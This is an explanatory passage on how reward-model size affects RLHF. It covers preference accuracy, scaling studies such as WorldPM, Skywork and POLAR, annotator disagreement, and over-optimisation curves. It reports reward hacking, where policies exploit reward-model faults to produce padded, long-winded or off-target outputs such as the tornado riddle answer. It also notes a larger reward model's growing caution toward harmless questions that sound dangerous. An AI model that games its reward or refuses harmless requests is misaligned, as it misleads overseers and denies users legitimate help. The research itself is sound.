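# Do larger reward models bring generative models closer to human judgement?

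## Reward models and how their size, accuracy and effect are measured

Developers first train a generative model on a large collection of existing text, images or video. This teaches it what such material usually looks like, which differs from what a user would want. Developers therefore add a later stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then fine-tune the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Researchers call the generator being fine-tuned the policy.

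A reward model is usually built from a pretrained model, which can have anywhere from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to hundreds of billions. A larger reward model takes more compute to run, and it may have to score every output the policy produces during fine-tuning. The extra compute is justified if the larger model learns finer human preferences and the policy improves as a result.

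### From a person's choice to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of exchanges between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the officeholder can change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. It does not show how strongly the person preferred GPT-4's answer, or whether they chose it for the correct name or for the caution.

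To turn many such choices into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first answer with a probability of 69%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

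loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

The loss in this example is 0.37. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, it would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the labelled pairs, and a label to which the model assigned a low probability changes them more. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size of 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same 69%, because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

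The usual test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model puts in the same order as the label. It ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a correctly ordered pair counts the same whether the scores are 1.2 and 0.4 or 0.41 and 0.40.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model gives each output a single number as its score. Some papers, including *RRC* (2026), call these models discriminative. Engineers build them by taking a pretrained language model, removing the final layer that predicts the next word, and attaching a small "regression head" that converts the network's internal summary of the prompt and output into a score. In LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a simple linear head adds only about 4,096 weights. Nearly all of a reward model's parameters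 are therefore in the pretrained network, and making the reward model larger means starting from a different and usually more capable language model.

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and uses its output as the judgement. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show the model two images made from the same prompt, ask whether one is better than the other, and use the probability of the word "yes" as the reward. Other generative reward models write "A" or "B", sometimes after a passage of reasoning.

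Reasoning before giving a verdict can make a reward model more accurate. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter network to judge either immediately or after reasoning. Averaged over three benchmarks of labelled pairs, it scored 77.6 when it gave its verdict in the first token (a word or piece of a word) and 84.2 when it reasoned first. But the reasoning uses hundreds of tokens per verdict, and a scalar reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base reached 83.2 after training on about 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 examples for the fast-slow model. Format and data can each shift accuracy by several points with no change in size, so an experiment on size has to keep both constant.

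### Fine-tuning the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy π to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own outputs, and π₀ is the policy before fine-tuning. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over outputs the policy now produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the policy has not changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change.

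Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the old policy produced the two answers with scores 1.2 and 0.4 equally often, the new policy at β = 1 produces them in the ratio 69 to 31, the same as the predicted preference. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 3,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference into near certainty, even if the scores are wrong.

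Real policies have too many possible outputs for anyone to apply that formula directly, so researchers use several other methods to pursue the same goal. The simplest is best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy produces N outputs for a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the current policy and changes its weights to make outputs more likely if they score better than a second network, the value function, predicted. It also limits the size of each step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't use a value function. It samples several outputs per prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

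Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) needs the reward model only to choose between two outputs. In the version in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the policy generates two new outputs, the reward model picks one, and the update makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. The reference is the policy before fine-tuning. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with each output's score replaced by β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference.

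Methods like these are difficult to apply to diffusion image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute. *ImageReward*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem with reward feedback learning (ReFL). As *OneReward* (2025) describes it, ReFL stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image from there, scores that image, and passes the gradient of the score back into the generator, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the score. That makes ReFL efficient, but *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) warns that it also raises the risk of the generator exploiting the reward model's faults.

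### Two links between size and a better policy

Whether a larger reward model produces a better policy depends on whether size improves preference accuracy and whether greater accuracy improves the policy. Researchers can test the first without fine-tuning a policy, by training reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs and counting correct rankings. They measure in-distribution accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on pairs from other sources. To test the second, they train a policy against each reward model and grade the policy's outputs.

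A larger reward model can be more accurate without bringing the generative model closer to human judgement, because accuracy is measured on a fixed set of output pairs, while during fine-tuning the reward model scores only what the generative model currently produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when those outputs differ much from the benchmark's. They soon do, because fine-tuning is meant to change them. It changes them in the direction of higher scores, so the generative model drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

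A reward model's accuracy may reveal little about its effect on a generative model. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest score to a certain kind of padded, confident answer. If such answers appear in one labelled pair in a thousand, fixing the fault would raise preference accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if a policy writes one such answer in a thousand, best-of-N sampling with N = 1,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and it will select one whenever they appear. Training the policy with PPO or GRPO would have a larger effect, because the policy would learn to write only such answers.

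Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by an independent measure falls. Liu and colleagues list the forms this takes in practice, such as repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people dislike. A larger reward model may have fewer faults of this kind, but its preference accuracy is not enough to establish whether it does. Reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's outputs, also matters because it affects how fast the policy learns.

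### Four yardsticks for the trained policy

Experiments on the second link grade the finished policy with human raters, a gold evaluator, a language model as judge, or tasks that have checkable answers. These methods provide very different evidence about human judgement.

The only direct evidence comes from human raters, who compare outputs from the policy before and after fine-tuning, or from policies trained against different reward models. The project page of *ImageReward* reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion, after ReFL, beat its untuned version in human evaluation with a win rate of 58.4%. This is a modest edge, since identical models would score 50%. Such ratings may not hold for people or prompts outside the study, and they cost too much to repeat at every step of a long training run.

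A gold evaluator is a fixed model that stands in for people throughout an experiment. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one, and then froze it. They used it to label the pairs on which they trained smaller reward models (the proxy reward models), and later to grade the policies trained against those proxies. With a gold evaluator, experimenters can collect as many verdicts as they like, and they know exactly which preferences the proxy was supposed to reproduce. This evaluator agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but all of those stories were written by humans, and Raychev and colleagues say the result does not establish its reliability on stories a policy writes after optimisation. An experiment of this type can show that a larger proxy brings a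 policy closer to the evaluator, but not whether readers would agree.

The third measure, a language model judge, is a general-purpose model instructed to compare or score outputs. Its value depends on how well it agrees with people on the task, and that agreement varies enormously. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare AI-made posters, logos and similar work, and gave the same comparisons to six open-weight models that accept images. The models agreed with the majority of designers on 51% to 54% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models picked the same position in 44% to 87% of pairs, which means they were often responding to the order. Size did not help. Three models from one family, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, scored 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6%. Design is a hard case, and stronger models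 may do better, but the result is a good reason to check how well a judge agrees with people before trusting its grades.

Judges also differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each of five judges as the source of reward, using the same marking scheme. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the untrained policy scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored from 0.296 to 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst. Answers also became much longer under several of the judges. If the reward model that trains a policy and the judge that grades it both give higher scores to longer answers, excess length will raise the grade.

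Tasks with checkable answers can measure a reward model's effect without relying on opinion. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested its policies on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Answer keys or test runs determine the scores, so persuasive wording and biased graders can't raise them. A gain on these tasks shows that the reward model steered the policy towards correct answers, which people presumably want, but it doesn't measure tone, tact, style or beauty, the qualities for which developers originally needed human preferences.

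### Disagreement as a ceiling on accuracy

Two people comparing the same outputs often disagree about which is better, and no reward model can then agree with both. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, by Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each pair. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices close. They regard 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and their best model reached 65.7%.

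That bound may be too low, because the label on each pair is the majority of three votes, which is more reliable than a single vote. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which experts were equally likely to choose either option, no model could match more than about 71% of the labels. If instead every pair had a true favourite, and each expert independently missed it 17% of the time, two experts would still agree on only about 72% of pairs, but a model that always found the favourite would match 92% of the majority labels. The real ceiling lies somewhere between 71% and 92%, and the rate of agreement alone is not enough to determine it.

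Other measurements suggest that some of the disagreement is carelessness or oversight. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who relabelled pairs without AI tools matched the original human labels on 81% of the uncontroversial pairs and 76% of the potentially controversial ones. A procedure that combined language models with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports and agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. However, annotators can defer to one another in discussion as well as correct mistakes.

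Annotators will plainly keep disagreeing about some pairs. Zhu and colleagues found that their panels of five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs. A model that was right on every clearer pair and guessed on those would reach 76.7% accuracy, and a single designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A reward model with 74% accuracy on labels like these has little room to improve, though the same accuracy would be poor on uncontroversial pairs. If accuracy levels off as parameters increase, the larger networks may therefore have stopped improving, or there may be nothing more to learn from the labels. Distinguishing between these explanations requires at least a measured rate of agreement among the annotators.

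## How preference accuracy changes with the number of parameters

Since 2020, researchers have trained reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons and found that the benefit of size depends heavily on what the test pairs contain. Larger models are clearly better at recognising correct answers and planted errors, but size helps less in predicting votes based on taste. Better training data can outweigh a tenfold difference in size.

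### Early measurements, 2020 to 2022

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the parameters raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the data by about 1.1. The number of parameters doubles a little over six times between the smallest model and the largest, which adds about 11 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human.

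The researchers also tested whether the reward models were sensitive to small differences in meaning. In one test, labellers made minimal edits that improved a summary. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. In another test, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary. The smaller model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. The larger model also agreed with labellers more often on summaries of news articles, which neither model was trained on, at 66.5% compared with 62.4% for the smaller model. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

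These gains are consistent with larger models picking up more detail in the text. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model still had a strong bias toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Two years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic covered a much wider range. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the comparisons about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

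accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴))

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore score about 72%.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm beside the formula, but an appendix on rating scores equates (log 10)/400 with about 1/174, which is true only of the natural logarithm (log 10 ≈ 2.303). If the fit uses the same convention, ten times the parameters adds 0.007 × 2.303, or 1.6 percentage points, and ten times the data adds 0.015 × 2.303, or 3.5 points. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula then gives 65.7% for the 13-million-parameter model and 71.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model, so a 4,000-fold increase in size adds less than six points.

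Whatever the base of the logarithm, the formula implies that doubling the number of comparisons raises accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by 2^(0.015/0.007), or about 4.4. Ten times the data raises accuracy as much as about 140 times the parameters. Bai and colleagues had asked whether, in practice, to collect more comparisons or train larger models, and for their helpfulness data the formula strongly supports collecting more comparisons.

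Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the parameters raises accuracy more than doubling the data, the opposite of what the formula gives. They estimated a gain of 1.1 points from doubling the data, close to the formula's 1.0, but 1.8 points from doubling the parameters, where the formula gives only 0.5. Bai and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained their own models on the Reddit summaries. Accuracy on that dataset did not follow the fit and changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be connected to the summaries having come from a model with 6 billion parameters. A jump like that within the range Stiennon and colleagues tested would make the average gain per doubling look large. Whatever the reason, the gain per doubling on one set of comparisons does not reliably predict the gain on another.

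Average accuracy also doesn't show a benefit of size that Bai and colleagues found when they trained reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The large model was better at applying each standard to the conversations where it belonged. The harmlessness comparisons came from separate conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often the better reply to a harmful request and the worse reply to an ordinary one. When they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

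Larger reward models still had some obvious faults. In one test pair, a person asks how US presidential elections work. The reward models strongly preferred a fluent, detailed reply that gave the wrong number of electors over one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand, so the pair was unlike the model-written text in the training data. Accuracy also fell when both replies scored highly, which is a concern for fine-tuning because a policy will produce more of these pairs as it improves.

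### OpenAI's choice of a 6-billion reward model

OpenAI made InstructGPT, its first instruction-following models, by fine-tuning versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, because this saved a lot of compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The instability was also a problem for PPO's value function, which they initialized from the reward model. In preliminary tests, the smaller reward model had led to equally strong policies.

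The 6-billion-parameter reward model predicted labellers' choices about as often as the labellers agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time. In a test that split the labellers into five groups and left one out of training, reward models were 72.4% accurate for the labellers they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for the group left out. Using 6 billion parameters was a sensible engineering choice, but it left open how much more a larger model could have learned, which the agreement rate alone does not determine, as with the experts who compared research reports.

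### Knowledge and taste in models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

These early reward models learned from limited numbers of human comparisons, which may have been too few for a large network's advantage to appear. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) got more data by using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They sampled two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the questioner's acceptance as an extra vote. This produced about 15 million pairs, on which they trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using the same settings. This comparison is the most direct test available of whether larger reward models learn subtler preferences, because the data are fixed, the range of sizes is wide and the evaluations measure different kinds of preference separately.

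Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets throughout training and sorted the sets into three groups. The adversarial group contains answers with deliberate flaws, such as planted factual errors or polished but off-topic writing. Loss on all three adversarial sets fell steadily for every model size, and the larger models had lower losses.

The six objective sets contain correct and incorrect answers to questions on mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, and to instructions that a program can check. Here the three sizes behaved differently:

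- The 1.5-billion model did not improve on any of the six as it saw more StackExchange pairs.
- The 7-billion model improved slightly on one programming set and on instruction following, but became worse on harder sets, including GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.
- The 72-billion model improved on all six.

Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. The experiment tested only three sizes, with none between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually. However, the largest model learned something from the votes that transferred to difficult questions, while the smallest model, trained on the same votes, did not.

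The subjective group's preferences came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers; from trained annotators following guidelines, in a dataset called HelpSteer2; and from GPT-4. At every model size, loss on these sets soon stopped falling or even rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did not differ notably from each other.

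A later part of the same study allows a direct comparison of accuracy, which is not the same as loss. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, without the StackExchange stage, on RLHFlow, an open collection of about 800,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair correctly, after a correction for style.

| Test pairs, from Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | 72 billion | Change |
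|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by Chatbot Arena visitors | 66.2% | 68.1% | +2.0 |
| Helpfulness, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 78.7% | 79.3% | +0.6 |
| Harmlessness, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 62.9% | 60.5% | −2.4 |
| Planted factual errors | 82.2% | 85.7% | +3.5 |
| Polished but wrong or off-topic answers | 83.4% | 87.9% | +4.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% | +11.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 62.5% | +5.2 |
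| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 75.1% | 82.3% | +7.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 79.0% | 79.4% | +0.4 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold raised accuracy by 11 points on general knowledge and by 2.0 points on ordinary users' votes. The second figure is close to the 1.6 points that Bai and colleagues' formula predicts for very different data. A larger language model has learned more facts and makes fewer reasoning mistakes, so a reward model built on it can more often identify the right answer. This is of limited use when both answers are acceptable and the voter just liked one better.

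Individual rows need some caution because each column comes from a single trained model. The gain was 0.4 points on MATH but about 11 points on a set of answers that another benchmark drew from the same competition problems.

### Whether a liking for length counts as human judgement

Wang and colleagues think that style explains part of the flat result on subjective tests. People and AI judges often favour answers that are longer or have more headings, lists and bold text. Early in training, the StackExchange models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. StackExchange voters did favour longer answers somewhat, but the models relied on length too much at first, and less as they grew and were trained on more data. A model that relies less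 on length will score lower on a test whose labels favour longer answers.

To check this, they fitted a second model to each test set. It predicted the label from the differences between the two responses in reward score, length, lists, headings and bold text. This model accounts for any style preference in the labels, so a reward model is no longer penalised for lacking it. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

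In a further experiment, the benefit of a larger reward model similarly depended on what the AI judge was told to value. A 7-billion-parameter policy generated 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks, and the 7-billion and 72-billion StackExchange models each selected the answer it scored highest. The larger model tended to select shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to look for concise answers, its selections were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the output that is best from a human perspective, its advantage became clear only after a correction for length.

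Style is an incomplete explanation. Correcting for it hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so it cannot be why more training failed to help there. Wang and colleagues leave that failure as an open question. They suspect that StackExchange voters' preferences also conflict with the test annotators' in other ways.

The other weakness is that the correction treats a preference for length and formatting as a distortion to remove. This is reasonable if voters are skimming and take length as a sign of effort, and the stability of the HelpSteer2 results suggests that careful annotators are less swayed by length. But some readers want more detail or find headings useful. A reward model that gives no credit for these matches their judgement less well, so the uncorrected score is fairer for them. Larger reward models assessed content more accurately in this experiment, but whether they also predicted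 what people want more accurately depends on how much of the preference for style one accepts as real.

The larger model also learned a standard for safety that differed from the labels. As the StackExchange models trained, loss on a harmlessness test fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, levelled off for the 7-billion model and rose for the 72-billion model. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to growing caution about questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as those about weapons in a game.

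### A falling loss and flat accuracy

The most regular relationship between size and performance comes from a method called POLAR. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the validation loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

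The curve accounts for almost 99% of the variation in loss between the five models (R² = 0.9886). This shows that the improvement was predictable, but doesn't measure how large it was. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0425), or about 0.91. Over the range tested, the formula gives a fall in loss from about 0.42 to 0.37.

The improvement is also at a task that involves no human judgement. In POLAR's pre-training, the reward model receives a prompt and three outputs, two from the same language model and one from a different one. Training raises the score of the matching pair above that of the mismatched pair. A network could reduce its loss by learning that one language model often uses numbered lists and another often opens with a compliment, but neither habit determines which output a person would prefer. Only a separate, later round of fine-tuning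 uses human rankings.

Even if people had supplied the labels, loss could fall while accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a reward model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on three pairs and 40% on a fourth. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%, and its average loss is 0.61. If further training raises the three correct probabilities to 80% and leaves the fourth unchanged, the loss drops to 0.40, but accuracy is still 75% because the model agrees with people on the same three pairs.

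Dou and colleagues' own preference tests show that the power law guarantees little about preference accuracy. Their finished reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, performed about equally well. On science and engineering questions, for example, they beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 and 26.2 points respectively. Versions that skipped pre-training, and so never learned the task that the power law describes, were also competitive. However, the 7-billion-parameter model trained better policies than the smaller one, so the preference tests may have missed a real difference.

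### When data and training method matter more than size

POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The two models had different training data, and POLAR compares each candidate with a reference answer. In these tests, the reference was the top-ranked answer, and the reward model had to choose between the second and third. The researchers also tried giving the competing models the reference in the prompt, but those models had not been trained to use one.

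*Skywork-Reward-V2* allows a cleaner comparison because its reward models all trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. The table compares them with the best earlier open reward model, INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on different data. Factuality is part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The last two columns come from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model puts substance ahead of style. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate presentation, and in its hard pairs, the wrong answer does.

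| Reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Average of seven benchmarks | Chatbot Arena votes | Factuality | Style, easy | Style, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 58.2 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 79.8 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.1 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 91.5 | 67.8 |
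| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion (other data) | 73.8 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 |

Within each model family, with the data fixed, every increase in size raised the average score. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena votes and by 21.6 on factuality. Scores barely changed on the easy style pairs but rose by 15.3 points on the hard ones. These results match WorldPM's finding that larger models recognise facts better and rely less on presentation, while their accuracy on people's votes improves by less.

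The choice of base model mattered almost as much as the increase from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Of the two 8-billion-parameter models, which used the same data, the one built on Llama 3.1 averaged 6.5 points more than the one built on Qwen3. The difference between the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models was 8.4 points. Readers who compare sizes across families can therefore easily mistake the effect of a better base model for the effect of size.

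The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model had a higher average score than the 70-billion INF-ORM and beat it on five of the seven benchmarks. The two models were trained on different data, so the result shows how much the training pairs can make up for size. Wang and colleagues' 72-billion model, trained on RLHFlow, scored 67.6% on Chatbot Arena votes without correction for style. The 1.7-billion Skywork model got the same score, although the two teams may have calculated the scores slightly differently.

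The advantage also depends on the quality of the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the developers' starting model. Curated pairs kept raising the score, and an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best 70-billion-parameter model after training on about 290,000 of them. Labels checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had guidelines, search engines and other tools.

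Much smaller models can do well on some categories. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used ModernBERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Each reward model's input was a prompt and two answers, followed by a sentence saying that the better option was choice [blank]. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and tested them on RewardBench, an older benchmark of labelled pairs.

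| Reward model in Pan | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialists with 150 and 400 million parameters learned from the same datasets, although Pan tuned the training settings separately for each. The larger ones scored 8 points higher overall. But dividing the work among specialists mattered more than this increase in size, since the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the single 400-million-parameter model.

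The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is much less controlled. Pan acknowledges that the results are not directly comparable, because the small models see both answers at once, whereas reward models on RewardBench normally score each answer separately. The data and the division into specialists also differ.

Pan's 400-million-parameter specialist matched the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning but scored 11 points lower on chat. These results are only weak evidence against WorldPM. The reasoning pairs in RewardBench are fairly easy, and Wang and colleagues' ordinary 7-billion-parameter model already scored 95.9% on them, which left little room for size to help. Pan attributes the weak chat score partly to ModernBERT's lack of training on conversations, and one training pass through a set of conversations raised that score from 78.8 to 83.9.

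Reward models can also improve without human comparisons or more parameters. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026) describes a pilot study that built preference pairs from the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and accuracy on its mathematics questions by up to 16.1. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Skywork series added 7.2 points on the same benchmark. Each gain in the pilot study compares a model with itself before the extra training, so differences in size cannot explain it, and models from several families and of several sizes improved. However, these figures are best cases, and the largest gains were in mathematics, the subject of the training text. They are better evidence that the reward models learned to recognise sound mathematics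 than that they learned what people prefer.

The task given to a generative reward model can make size seem more important than it is. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports that the accuracy of general-purpose models instructed to act as judges drops by 41% on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper proposes FLIP, a method in which the model reasons backwards from an answer instead of judging it. With FLIP, 13 small models from several families became strong reward models. The proposed explanation is that small models are much worse at judging text than at generating it, so part of their lower accuracy comes from being asked to judge.

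## Reward models trained on simulated human preferences

Higher preference accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, so researchers have also optimised policies against reward models of different sizes and graded the outputs at many points during optimisation. In one of these experiments, a policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all. People can't rate that many, so a gold evaluator rates them instead.

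### A policy that improves and then gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold evaluator. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies, whose accuracy was close to chance.

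They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge answer to 0.90 for the tornado answer, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for a single prompt vary a lot, and the regular curves appear only in averages over many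 prompts.

The curves have a simple form when the horizontal axis is d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and in both formulas β sets how quickly the gains erode. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes to fit the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

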